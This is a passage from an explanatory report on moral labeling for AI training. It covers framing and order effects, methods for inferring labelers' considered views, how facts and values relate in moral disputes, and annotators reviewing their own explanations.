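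They also tried to eliminate the order effect. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long and were more likely to rate the two cases differently, but the order influenced them just as much. The effect was also no smaller among the 77% of philosophers who already knew the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, the 40% who said they had held a stable opinion on them before the experiment, or the 20% who claimed expertise. Among professors who specialized in ethics, the share who rated the two cases the same rose from 26% to 56% when Switch came second, compared with a rise from 42% to 52% for the other philosophers. This comparison included only 99 ethicists, so the larger shift may be due to chance.

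The finding about principles held up less well. In 2015 the order of the cases had no detectable effect on whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect (59% and 62%). But philosophers who had seen Drop and those who had seen Push answered differently on another principle, whether it matters morally that someone does harm face to face.

If a labeler's principles shift with the examples they have just read, a researcher running the own-standards test who asks for the principles right after the labels may get a justification of those labels instead of an independent check on them.

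### Lives saved and lives lost

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants also judged versions of a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced in 1981. A disease will kill 800 people unless the government acts. One program saves 200 of them for certain, while the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Half of the descriptions gave the number of people who "will be saved", and the other half gave the number who "will die". The expected number of deaths is the same for both programs under either wording.

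Among philosophers judging their first such problem, 79% chose the gamble when the description mentioned deaths and 32% when it mentioned lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%. Everyone then judged a second problem with the opposite wording and a different scenario, such as a nuclear accident if the first had been about a disease. Their answers to the second problem were less extreme, as if the first description still influenced them.

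Framing effects on moral judgments are usually smaller than this. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. In each experiment, researchers described the same options in terms of either good or bad outcomes, and participants judged a matter of harm, fairness, honesty, loyalty or the like. In experiments where different people saw the two wordings, the two groups' average ratings differed by half a standard deviation overall (d = 0.50). The standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings vary. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 69% of the people who saw the higher-rated wording gave a rating above the other group's average, compared with 50% if the wording had no effect.

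The size of the effect varied widely around this average. About 80% of the variation in results came from differences between experiments rather than sampling error, and the standard deviation of the underlying effects was about 0.32. If those effects follow a bell curve, most lie between about −0.1 and 1.1, a range that includes very large effects and a few that are absent or slightly reversed. Little of this spread has been explained. The original disease problem produced a somewhat larger effect than other scenarios (0.55 against 0.46), but the effect did not differ significantly by whether lives were at stake, whether the participants were students, or whether they took part online.

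Small experiments that found small effects were also suspiciously rare, and many results fell just inside the conventional threshold for statistical significance. Both patterns suggest that journals were less likely to publish weak results, or that researchers adjusted their analyses until an effect appeared. McDonald and colleagues added 93 estimated results to stand in for the missing ones, which reduced the combined effect to 0.22. With an effect of that size, about 59% of one group would score above the other group's average, compared with 69% before the correction.

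This correction goes too far, at least for the disease problem. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* estimates that effect at about 0.60. This matches the result of the Many Labs replication project, which pooled data from all its participating laboratories, so selective publication could not have affected it. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries found almost the same effect. These checks do not cover other kinds of moral scenarios, for which the effect probably lies between McDonald and colleagues' two estimates.

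### Intention first, or outcome first

Order can matter within a single story too. In *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* (Leloup, Meert and Samson, 2018), 37 French-speaking students read 64 short stories about everyday mishaps. In one, Steve puts a box of cans on a shelf above Nathan. Depending on the version, Steve believes the shelf will break or believes it will hold, and it then either holds or breaks and hurts Nathan. Some versions gave Steve's belief first and others gave the outcome first. The students then had four seconds to decide how many punishment tokens, from 0 to 6, Steve deserved.

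Students gave more weight to whichever fact came last, a recency effect. When Steve expected the shelf to break but it held, they gave him 3.31 tokens if his belief came last and 3.02 if the harmless outcome did. When he expected no harm but Nathan was hurt, they gave him slightly fewer tokens if his innocent belief came last, though this difference was only marginally significant. Order made little difference when the belief and the outcome matched. Even the larger shifts were under a third of a token, and intention mattered far more than outcome in either order.

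A second experiment varied the order of the questions. Students who first rated how wrong some of the acts were gave less punishment for accidental harm (an average rating of 1.59) than students who answered the punishment question first (2.36). Ratings of wrongness were the same in either order. Leloup and colleagues think a clear question influences an ambiguous one that follows it, but not the other way round. Wrongness depends mostly on intention, whereas people may reasonably disagree about how much punishment should depend on the outcome. The same explanation could apply to trolley cases, in which judging Push first lowers opinions of Switch far more than judging Switch first improves opinions of Push.

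### Do the effects make moral judgments unreliable?

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a Duke University philosopher who worked on the meta-analysis, has used these results against moral intuitionism, the view that people can be justified in holding some moral beliefs without inferring them from anything else. Intuitionists usually defend such beliefs by saying that the process that produces them is reliable, meaning that most of its verdicts are correct. Sinnott-Armstrong argues that when the process produces conflicting verdicts under two equivalent wordings, at least one verdict must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. If this happens often enough, the process is unreliable, and people need independent support for its verdicts before they trust them.

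McDonald and colleagues say that the acceptable rate of error in moral judgments depends on what is at stake. A rate that is harmless in a questionnaire may be unacceptable in decisions that can break up a family. They conclude only that intuition by itself does not justify people's moral judgments, and do not claim that these judgments are never justified.

Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that moral intuitions are fairly reliable, since about 80% of those subject to framing do not change with the frame. The philosopher Joshua May similarly argued that framing affects only a minority of moral judgments, and those only slightly. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, dispute his estimates and add that the effects would be a problem even if the estimates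 were right.

Demaree-Cotton's figure comes from subtracting the percentages in two groups that saw different wordings, which gives only the net movement. If 70% of one group says "wrong" and 50% of the other does, the gap is 20 points, but fewer than 80% of people may be unmoved. The first wording might lead 30% to say "wrong" who otherwise would not, and stop 10% who otherwise would, so the verdicts of 40% would depend on the wording. McDonald and colleagues also object that a single percentage hides differences between people and between kinds of judgment.

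Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that researchers need to show each participant both versions of a case, because only then can they count how many people change their judgment. They did this for four types of framing effect and regard the results as stronger evidence that some moral judgments, though not all, are unreliable.

The gap between groups gives a minimum error rate if each person has a correct answer to an item that does not depend on the wording, and half of the people see each wording. Anyone whose answer would change with the wording is wrong under one of the two versions. If 20% would change their answers, at least 10% of the answers are wrong, whichever wording is misleading. The philosophers' answers to the disease problem had a gap of 47 points, so on these assumptions at least 23.5% of those answers were wrong. The true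 rate may be much higher because a person can give the same mistaken answer under both wordings, as Ben would in the bakery case.

Andow (2016) argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that framing can change how strongly people hold a moral verdict even when the verdict stays the same. Many datasets of moral labels record only the verdict, so a developer would not see this effect. It would change the data, however, where labelers rate items on a scale or say how much better one answer is.

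### When order or wording gives a reason

All of these arguments assume that the order or wording is irrelevant, but sometimes it may be relevant. The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar think order effects can be a sign of good reasoning. On their account, someone who condemns Push and then reads Switch may see no morally relevant difference between the two acts and feel bound to judge them alike. They call this consistency reasoning. A labeler who reasons this way has used the first case to judge the second, and would not want to withdraw the second label.

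In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, Rehren and Blunden (2024) object that none of the experiments Campbell and Kumar rely on was designed to measure consistency reasoning, and that other explanations fit the results. Reading Push may make people revise their beliefs about the kind of situation Switch describes, or it may draw their attention to a causal pattern, killing one person to save others, that they then notice in Switch. Rehren and Blunden add that the shift in the 2012 experiment was only half a point on a seven-point scale, which is small for a change of moral outlook. The 2015 experiment found a shift twice as large for Switch, but it used the same unusual kind of dilemma, and it is uncertain whether the result would carry over to everyday moral questions.

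The experiments were also not designed to separate learning from distortion. Participants rated the first case before seeing the second, so someone who approved of Switch, then read Push and decided the two were equally bad, could not go back and change the first rating. If people could revise all their ratings at the end, an order effect that came from learning would disappear, and one that remained would be much harder to defend. In the closest existing test, participants considered the doctrine of double effect after both cases, and the order of the cases changed philosophers' answers in 2012 but not in 2015. It is also doubtful that specialists in ethics could learn much from a trolley problem they had known for years.

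Wording can also change which outcomes people think are being described. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". The item would then be underspecified, because the two descriptions would refer to different outcomes, and it would make sense to choose the certain program when the description mentions survivors and the gamble when it mentions deaths. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have affected the second problem as much as the first, but it affected the second less. They also expect experts to know that the numbers are meant to be exact. However, they accept that there may be other ways to interpret these effects as rational.

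Someone, ideally the labeler, has to decide for each item whether an influence is irrelevant. In Leloup and colleagues' study, students punished accidents less severely after thinking about whether the acts were wrong. Some might say that the earlier question reminded them that intentions matter, and others that it made them forget about the victim.

### Whose answer is it? The consistent-judge method

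An experiment with random assignment can show that wording influences labels, and roughly by how much, but not which answer a person would stand by. If 70% say "wrong" under one wording and 50% under another, either figure might be closer to what people really think. Developers who pool equal numbers of labels from each wording will get 60%, but one or both wordings may have distorted the answers, so the average may not reflect people's considered views.

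*Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2020), by the economists Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck, presents a method for inferring people's preferences when framing affects their choices. Their example is pension saving, where far more employees take part if the employer enrolls them automatically than if they have to sign up. Goldin and Reck start with the people who would make the same choice either way, reasoning that such a choice is good evidence of what a person wants. Applying the method to moral labels requires the further assumption that the first wording may push people toward "wrong" but pushes nobody away from it.

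With 70% and 50%, the steps are as follows.

1. Anyone who says "wrong" under the second wording would also say it under the first, so 50% of people always say "wrong".
2. Anyone who says "not wrong" under the first wording would also say it under the second, so 30% never say "wrong".
3. The remaining 20% switch with the wording.
4. Among the 80% who are consistent, 50 / 80 = 62.5% say "wrong" and 37.5% say "not wrong".
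5. The 20% who switch might all be "wrong" by their own standards, or none of them might be, so the share in the full population lies between 50% and 70%.

The 62.5% describes only the consistent judges. Goldin and Reck stress that applying it to everyone requires knowing how people's preferences are related to their sensitivity to the frame. With moral labels, the two are likely related, since people who feel strongly that an act is wrong are probably harder to sway than people who can see both sides. If the switchers would split evenly on reflection, the overall share is 60%, the same as the pooled average. If they would split like the consistent judges, it is 62.5%. Pooling the two wordings therefore implicitly assumes that the switchers would split evenly.

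The width of the range depends on how many people switch. Among the philosophers who judged the disease problem, 32% would always choose the gamble, 21% never would, and 47% would switch. The consistent judges favor the gamble by about 60 to 40, but support in the whole group could be anywhere from 32% to 79%, so the majority could be for or against it.

The one-way assumption is also not always safe. In the earlier example, where the first wording led 30% of people to say "wrong" and another 10% not to, only 40% would always say "wrong" and 20% never would. About 67% of the consistent judges would then say "wrong", and the possible range would widen to between 40% and 80%. The assumption fails most easily when a wording has different associations for different groups. Describing a protest as "civil disobedience" might make some labelers more lenient and others less so.

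Correcting for ordinary slips also changes the calculation. At the equal-slips model's 7.6% slip rate, the 70% under the first wording would correspond to a settled share of about 74%, while the 50% would not change. Nearly 24% of judges would then switch, and the consistent judges would split about 65 to 35.

Asking the same people about both wordings would avoid the one-way assumption, but the timing of the questions creates problems. If the questions come close together, the first answer affects the second, as it did with the disease and the nuclear accident. If they come weeks apart, some people will change their answers for reasons unrelated to the wording. Once a researcher has identified the switchers, only the own-standards test can settle what they think. The consistent-judge method can show when that test is unnecessary, because a developer does not need to ask if every value in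 the range would lead to the same decision.

### Are stronger models free of these effects?

Replacing human labelers with a language model may not avoid the problem. In the first of four studies in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. When a moral rule conflicted with the greater good, the models showed a stronger omission bias than the people did, meaning a stronger preference for doing nothing over acting.

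Next, they reworded the question so that the same decision called for "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. Most models leaned toward "no" in both versions, so their advice could reverse when only the phrasing changed. The human participants showed no such bias. A further study found both tendencies in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

A model that answers "no" both when asked whether someone should act and when asked whether they should refrain has given incompatible advice, which is an error whatever one thinks about the dilemma. Omission bias is harder to classify, because many people believe on reflection that doing harm is worse than allowing it. A model that prefers inaction more strongly than the public does departs from the public's values, but whether it is also mistaken depends on how much the difference between doing and allowing harm matters morally.

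Cheung and colleagues also compared models before and after fine-tuning, the additional training that turns a general text predictor into a chatbot. The biases probably come from this stage. If so, a model can have a framing effect that its labelers lack. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier. Companies revise their fine-tuning with every generation, so current models may have weaker, stronger or different biases.

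Models are much easier to test than people. A developer can put both versions of every item to a model in separate conversations, so the first answer cannot influence the second. Repeating each question many times separates random variation from the effect of the wording. These tests identify the items where the wording changes the model's answer, without assuming that it shifts answers in only one direction. The developer must still decide which of two conflicting answers to use. One option is to show the model both answers and ask it to choose, but the developer must then also vary their order in case the model tends to choose the one it reads last.

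## Moral disputes that turn on facts

Repeated labels and reworded items do not reveal mistakes like Ben's, because he would keep his false belief about the bread throughout. A more direct test is to change the factual assumption and see whether the verdict changes.

### Changing the assumption

Wainryb (1991), in *Understanding Differences in Moral Judgments*, studied what she called informational assumptions, the beliefs about the world that a moral judgment relies on. For example, two parents may disagree about spanking, one thinking that it teaches children to behave and the other that it only frightens them. They may both accept that a parent should cause a child pain only if the child benefits. A researcher can ask the first parent to suppose that spanking teaches nothing, and the second to suppose that it works. If both parents reverse their judgments, they were disagreeing about the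 effects of spanking. If neither does, they disagree about something else, such as whether an adult may ever hit a child.

In a monograph published the same year, Turiel, Hildebrandt and Wainryb studied how people judge disputed social issues, including abortion. The test is hard to apply to abortion. Two people who agree on all the biology can still give different answers to the seemingly factual question "When does life begin?" because they disagree about whether an embryo counts as a person, which is at least partly a moral question.

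Womick, Kubin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Moral Disagreement via a Universal Harm-Based Mind*, a manuscript under review, that liberals and conservatives both condemn harm but make different assumptions about who or what is vulnerable to it, including the environment, marginalized groups, powerful people and the divine. They also report that changing these assumptions changes moral judgments. Evidence can show how badly a drought damages a river, but it is much less clear what evidence could show that someone has harmed something sacred.

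A clearer case is a claim about whether an action will work. *Utilitarian Moral Judgment Exclusively Coheres with Inference from Is to Ought* reports an experiment in which some participants read descriptions that strengthened the link between an action and its result. Others read about something that could prevent the result, or about other ways it might come about. People rated a utilitarian action, one justified by its consequences, as less right when something could prevent the result. Mentioning other possible causes had a similar effect, but its statistical significance was borderline. Ratings of an action justified by duty did not change significantly. We would expect these results if facts about consequences mainly affect judgments based on consequences, although the change in duty ratings was close enough to significance that a small effect is possible.

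Whether facts change people's moral labels can also depend on the question they are asked. *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* compared people who read a dilemma with its background story to people who read it without the story. The story explained that sacrificing one person was the only way to save the others and that it would succeed. This information made people more willing to choose the sacrifice but did not change how acceptable they found it, so a dataset containing only acceptability labels would not show the effect.

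In the own-standards test, the correction always arrives after a first answer. *Moral judgements of fairness-related actions are flexibly updated* lists several biases that could lead labelers to keep that answer. People tend to stay with an earlier decision, like an option more once they have chosen it, overlook information that doesn't fit their first impression, and adjust too little. The paper's main finding is nonetheless that people revise their judgments when new context arrives. A researcher could check for these biases by giving some labelers the facts before they label anything. If the labelers corrected afterward give the original verdict more often than those told the facts first, some of them were probably defending a first answer.

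### Correcting facts about the death penalty

In *What information shapes and shifts people's attitudes about capital punishment?* (2019), Miske, Schweitzer and Horne tried to correct people's real beliefs instead of asking them to imagine different ones. They randomly assigned Americans recruited online to one of two sets of arguments against common reasons for supporting the death penalty: that it deters murder, that it costs less than life imprisonment, and that murderers deserve it. The first set consisted of statistics. In the second, they gave no new facts but argued that each reason conflicted with other things the reader probably believed. For example, most people would not normally let cost decide whether someone lives or dies.

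Miske and colleagues had 405 participants after excluding people who failed attention checks. Participants rated their agreement with three statements on a seven-point scale both before and after reading the arguments. Average agreement fell by 0.68 points among people who read the statistics and 0.25 among the others. The statistics group also supported the death penalty less overall. The gap between the groups was smallest on statements about retribution, such as the claim that society has a right to revenge, as one would expect if people who want murderers to get what they deserve don't much care about deterrence rates.

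These results suggest that some people's support for the death penalty depended on false beliefs. But every participant read arguments against it, so some may have changed their answers because they could tell what the researchers wanted. The statistics were also one-sided. The one on deterrence was the share of experts who rejected the idea that the death penalty deters murder (88%), which measures expert opinion rather than the murder rate.

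Miske and colleagues were surprised to find that beliefs about cost predicted support for the death penalty better than beliefs about deterrence or the desire for retribution. They took this as a further reason to use statistics. But people may believe executions are cheap because they already support them, in which case correcting the belief would do little to change their support.

### When moral views shape factual beliefs

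Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, found evidence for this reverse influence. They surveyed more than 1,500 people about capital punishment, embryonic stem cell research, harsh interrogation and teaching high school students about condoms. Participants first said how right or wrong each policy was regardless of its consequences, and then what consequences they expected. On all four issues, people who saw a policy as inherently more immoral also expected it to do less good and more harm. Few thought a policy was wrong but effective, or right but harmful.

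The same happened with the footbridge dilemma. Compared with people who considered the push acceptable, those who considered it wrong thought it less likely to stop the trolley and expected the man to suffer more. This is a problem for any test that asks labelers to suppose a fact, because they may say they accept the fact but still judge the story they find more believable.

A correlation between moral and factual beliefs could mean only that people judge policies by their expected results. Liu and Ditto therefore ran an experiment, which Liu, Wojcik and Ditto describe in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*. Participants gave their moral and factual beliefs about capital punishment before and after reading one of two essays. One argued that the death penalty is inherently moral, the other that it is inherently immoral, and neither mentioned costs or benefits. The essays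 changed people's factual beliefs as well as their moral ones. Those who read that the death penalty is immoral became more likely to think that courts execute innocent people and less likely to think that the death penalty prevents crime.

Liu and colleagues report the same link between moral and factual beliefs for global warming, marijuana, vegetarianism, casual sex and same-sex marriage, but they did not extend their experiment to these topics. The closest independent experiment is in *Motivated political reasoning* (Barron, Becker and Huck, 2025), which surveyed 1,863 Americans in January 2020 about migration, animal welfare, gender equality, abortion, prostitution and same-sex marriage. One group answered factual questions on these topics. Another group first rated their agreement with related moral statements, then answered the same factual questions. Neither group received any new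 information.

Overall, the two groups held almost identical factual beliefs. But when Barron and colleagues separated people by political leaning, they found that stating their values had moved people on the left and on the right toward their own side's average belief, and the two shifts had largely canceled out. Giving people a financial reason to distort their beliefs had no effect. The experiment supports Liu and Ditto's conclusion that values can influence factual beliefs, but here the influence came from thinking about existing values, not from an argument that changed them.

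If a labeling project asks annotators for a moral label and then for the facts behind it, the label may influence what they report as fact. Asking about the facts first avoids this, but it may change the label by drawing annotators' attention to certain considerations.

Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, in *What Is Right Is Right*, use the term "factualization" for the way people construct factual-sounding justifications for their moral evaluations. Correcting a belief formed this way should not change the verdict. *Just wrong?* studies a related phenomenon, moral dumbfounding, in which people keep a verdict even when they cannot give reasons for it. In one of its studies, with 181 participants, the share who answered "wrong" changed by less than five percentage points on each of four scenarios after people were pressed for their reasons. These are net changes, so some people may have switched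 in opposite directions. People who keep a verdict without a reason may also have a value that they cannot put into words.

Some people think that moral considerations can justify a belief that the evidence does not support. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* found this in three studies of everyday situations, such as deciding whether a friend has committed a crime. Suppose a labeler approves of lying to the police for a friend because she believes he is innocent. If she is shown strong evidence of his guilt, she may reply that loyalty requires her to keep believing him. She is making a factual mistake by ordinary standards of evidence but not by her own, so the own-standards test would record her label as an expression of her values.

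### Where arguments about AI risk diverge

The reasons people give publicly can also help locate a disagreement. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used three language models to analyze what guests said about AI risk in long interviews on the Lex Fridman Podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. At each stage, two models worked independently, and the third compared their answers and made the final decision.

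1. The models summarized each guest's statements about the risks and effects of AI, and extracted 1,943 conclusions together with the premises behind them.
2. They sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and evaluations. They also added premises that a speaker had left unstated but that the argument needed.
3. On three topics, they paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, and asked whether one person could consistently hold both. If not, the pair counted as a disagreement.
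4. For each disagreement, they identified the premises that conflicted. A conflict counted as a root if settling the others would not make it disappear.

| Debate | Pairs compared | Pairs that disagreed | Forecasts | Causal claims | Current facts | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 9,182 | 82% | 26% | 40% | 19% | 11% |
| Jobs | 2,358 | 37% | 48% | 38% | 8% | 7% |
| Relationships | 1,030 | 26% | 11% | 42% | 7% | 33% of all conflicts |

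The last four columns give each type's share of the root conflicts, except for the final figure, which also includes conflicts that depend on others. In the first two debates, evaluations made up about 16% of premises but a smaller share of conflicts. Current facts were the most common type of premise overall, but speakers rarely disagreed about them. In the relationships debate, evaluations made up 26% of premises and 33% of conflicts. That debate contained only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, and the difference was not statistically significant.

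The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. By contrast, when Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes AI companions, gave evidence that they reduce loneliness, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute it. He doubted that comfort from an artificial partner was the kind of good that mattered.

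One objection is that speakers rarely state their values, so an analysis of transcripts would miss conflicts between those values. Koçak and colleagues reply that their method recovers unstated premises, and that 42.5% of the evaluations it found were unstated. They also cite an earlier project in which experts who disagreed about AI risk worked together for months. Those experts had plenty of time to discover a clash of values, but they too differed mainly over forecasts and causal claims.

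The first reply works for a value that an argument needs as a premise, but not for a value that made a forecast attractive. If Liu and Ditto are right, someone who finds AI companions distasteful may for that reason expect them to drive people apart, and the method would record this as a disagreement about causes. Koçak and colleagues say they make no claims about why speakers argue as they do. Two reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but checked them against the models' summaries of the interviews, so this is not evidence about the speakers' motives either.

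The second reply is stronger, but it covers only part of the study. The project it cites was about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. It does not show that people agree about what makes a relationship valuable. The participants' forecasts also barely converged, so a disagreement about forecasts can last even among people who share the relevant values and talk at length.

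The result probably does not carry over to moral labels in general. Podcast guests are mostly experts defending predictions about technology, while labelers usually judge a short story or an AI answer and give no reasons. A typical item also has consequences that are stated or obvious, which leaves less room to disagree about forecasts and more to disagree about values. The findings are more relevant to labels on advice about medicine, law or public policy, where a good answer depends on what will happen if someone follows it. Even the three AI debates differed in their mix of factual and value disagreements, so a developer would need to measure that mix for each type of item.

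### What correcting the facts can change

A model with more factual information than its labelers could correct Ben's mistake in the labels, even if many labelers shared it, but could not resolve Elif's objection.

Correction can also increase disagreement. All five labelers in the bakery case answered "unacceptable". If their false beliefs were corrected, Ana and Ben would switch to "acceptable", but Elif would not. Those beliefs had hidden a difference in values, so a developer should not treat rising agreement as the measure of success.

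The model also must not assume that everyone who holds a relevant false belief would change their label if corrected. Suppose 60 of 100 labelers call an act acceptable and 40 call it unacceptable, and 25 of the 40 hold a false belief that would support their verdict. A model that reverses all 25 labels predicts 85 "acceptable". But if researchers corrected the 25 in person, perhaps only 15 would switch, and the other ten would keep their verdict for another reason. The corrected split would then be 75 to 25, and the model would have wrongly reversed ten labels. The developer can instead correct a sample of the labelers who hold the false belief, measure how many switch (60% here), and apply that rate to the rest.

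The same check has to cover the 60 who approved. If 20 of them hold a false belief that favors the act, and 10 of those would change their verdict after learning the truth, the split becomes 65 to 35. A model would bias the labels if it corrected only one side's mistakes or showed labelers only the facts that favor one verdict, even if all the information it gave them was accurate.

Many of the disputed factual questions also have no settled answer. In the debates about jobs and human extinction, most root conflicts concerned forecasts or causal claims, and nobody can look up how future AI systems will affect employment. A more capable model might make better predictions, but labelers who defer to it would be relying on its forecasts rather than correcting a mistake they can see for themselves.

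### Would full information end moral disagreement?

Some philosophers think that moral disagreement would largely disappear if people knew all the relevant facts and reasoned well. Others expect some of it to remain. The American philosopher Richard Brandt's work offers some support for both views. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts, a process he named cognitive psychotherapy. People who went through this process might still want different things.

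Brandt's fieldwork among the Hopi of Arizona gave him a reason to doubt that agreement on the facts would settle every moral dispute. Hopi children kept birds as toys and played with them so roughly that the birds usually died, and adults saw little wrong with this. Brandt looked for a factual belief that could explain the attitude, such as the belief that birds feel no pain. He found none, and concluded that he and the Hopi disagreed about how much an animal's suffering matters.

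The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams argued that failing to find a factual belief that explains a moral disagreement is weak evidence that none exists. People in another culture may understand an act differently in ways that an outsider doesn't think to ask about. Her argument is hard to refute because no list of questions is complete, but accepting it makes it very hard to show that any disagreement is about values.

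In *How to Argue about Disagreement* (2008), John Doris and Alexandra Plakias tried to make the dispute over moral realism easier to settle with evidence. A moral realist who expects informed people to agree needs what they call a defusing explanation for each lasting disagreement, such as that one side has its facts wrong, is biased by self-interest, is reasoning badly, or starts from a mistaken general theory. They argue that some disagreements resist all of these explanations. One of their main examples comes from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who studied attitudes to honor in the United States by sending employers a letter from a job applicant who had killed a man in a fight over an insult involving his fiancée. Employers in the South and West responded more sympathetically than those in the North.

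A realist can reply that Southerners may believe that a man who ignores an insult invites worse treatment, which may have been true in some places and periods. If this causal belief explains their sympathy, the case is like the disagreement about spanking. The letters don't show whether it does, because nobody asked the employers to suppose that ignoring an insult was safe. Miske and colleagues' death penalty results suggest that, if asked, some people would change their verdict and others would keep it.

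Brian Leiter, a philosopher of law, thinks that philosophers are better evidence of genuine value disagreement. Utilitarians and Kantians have read each other's arguments for two centuries without converging, which is difficult to blame on ignorance of the facts. The example is less clean because expertise does not remove every irrelevant influence. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that professional philosophers' judgments were affected by the order in which they saw moral scenarios.

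Lasting disagreement would not prove that there are no moral truths. A realist can hold that some moral questions have no definite answer, or that one side is wrong even though learning more facts would not change its mind. But such a realist can no longer expect informed agreement to reveal the truth, or hope that a developer could find the right labels by correcting factual errors alone.

Connie Rosati questions whether "full information" describes a possible state of mind. Some facts can be fully appreciated only through experience, and the experiences needed to understand one way of life may leave a person unable to appreciate another. She also points out that the order in which someone learns facts can affect what they come to care about. A labeler who reads about the owner's losses and then the neighbor's hunger might judge Priya differently from one who reads the same facts in reverse,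 though both would be equally well informed. If a model always presented the facts in one order, its labelers might agree because of that order.

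## Annotators reviewing their own and each other's reasons

Researchers can also look for errors by asking labelers to write down why they gave each label and showing them these reasons again later. A labeler who rereads a reason after a month may notice that it depends on a misreading. Other labelers can review the reason too, but their objections don't show that the original labeler would withdraw the label.

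### Explain, wait, review

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, had annotators review their own and each other's reasons in natural language inference, a task with no moral content. VariErr is short for "variation versus error". In this task, annotators read two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decide whether the premise, if true, makes the hypothesis true ("entailment"), false ("contradiction") or neither ("neutral").

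The researchers drew 500 items from a collection that earlier annotators had disagreed about, so they expected plenty of disagreement. Their four annotators were computational linguistics students and the paper's first author.

1. Each annotator gave every item one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, which produced 1,933 explanations.
2. At least a month later, the annotators saw all the explanations for each item without names, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label.
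3. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the people who had given it approved their own explanation.

In one item, the premise is that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for a preprint (an advertising insert) because marginal costs are very low. The hypothesis is "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5."

| Annotator | Label | Explanation | Author's review | Review by the other three |
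|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neutral | The premise says how low the price may be, not how high | Approved | All approved |
| 2 | Contradiction | The premise says 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | Rejected | Two approved, one rejected |
| 3 | Neutral | The premise gives no maximum price | Approved | All approved |
| 4 | Entailment | "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper" | Rejected | All rejected |

"Entailment" and "contradiction" therefore count as errors, and "neutral" remains valid. If the researchers had gone by the majority of the other annotators, "contradiction" would have remained valid too. Annotator 2 was probably right to withdraw it, since a lowest price sets no upper limit. The two neutral explanations make this point, and reading them may have prompted the change.

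When annotators reviewed their own explanations, they did not approve 221 of them (11%), and 129 of the 878 labels (15%) counted as errors. When they reviewed each other's, 236 labels (27%) had no explanation that most of the other annotators approved. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also write that annotators identified errors on 188 of the 500 items. This figure presumably counts items with a rejected explanation, because 129 faulty labels can affect at most 129 items.

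Agreement between the annotators rose from 0.35 to 0.50 once the researchers removed the errors, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.69 when they kept only labels that passed peer review, partly because removing labels that other annotators reject automatically raises agreement. Items still had an average of 1.5 different labels after self-review, down from 1.76, so much of the original disagreement came from readings that at least one annotator still defended.

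### What a withdrawn label shows

VariErr comes close to the own-standards test because the label's author decides whether it was a mistake. For another item, an annotator chose "contradiction" because they thought "savor" meant to understand something rather than to enjoy it, then rejected that explanation in the second round. This is the same kind of mistake as Ben's about best-before dates. But if all four annotators had misunderstood the word, they would probably all have approved the explanation.

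Some withdrawals may not reflect errors. Annotators reviewed the explanations for labels, so they could reject a badly written explanation while still believing the label was right. A label chosen by several people was kept if at least one of their explanations was approved, but a label chosen by one person depended on a single explanation. Annotators may also have rejected some explanations by accident. If they had stood by everything they wrote but pressed the wrong key 5% of the time, they would have rejected about 97 explanations, almost half the actual number.

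Annotators can also change their standards as they work. One researcher interviewed by Harvey and colleagues said that checking one's own labels matters most in subjective tasks, because a coder's understanding of the concept develops during coding. A label withdrawn for this reason may have been correct by the annotator's earlier standards.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed VariErr in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, using ideas from psychological testing. They treated a label as a measurement that reflects the item's difficulty, the annotator's lasting tendencies, temporary circumstances such as tiredness, and the annotator's interpretation of the item. They then compared two definitions of error.

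- If an error is a departure from the group's consensus label, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of error. This comparison is somewhat circular, because Chew and colleagues used the pattern of labels to decide which items were ambiguous.
- If an error is an explanation that its author later rejected, ambiguous items had about a third lower odds of error. Annotators tended to stand by their readings of these items even when others disagreed.

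How often annotators rejected their own explanations hardly depended on the item but varied greatly from person to person. Chew and colleagues estimate that a typical annotator would reject about 7% of their own explanations, while someone one standard deviation above would reject about 21% and someone one standard deviation below about 2%. These estimates are rough, as they come from four people.

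Some annotators may have made more mistakes than others, or they may have been quicker to admit them. Chew and colleagues' analysis of all the reviews supports the second possibility. Approval depended heavily on who was judging and very little on who had written the explanation. If some annotators had made many more mistakes, everyone would have approved fewer of their explanations. Counting withdrawn labels therefore partly measures how strict annotators are with themselves.

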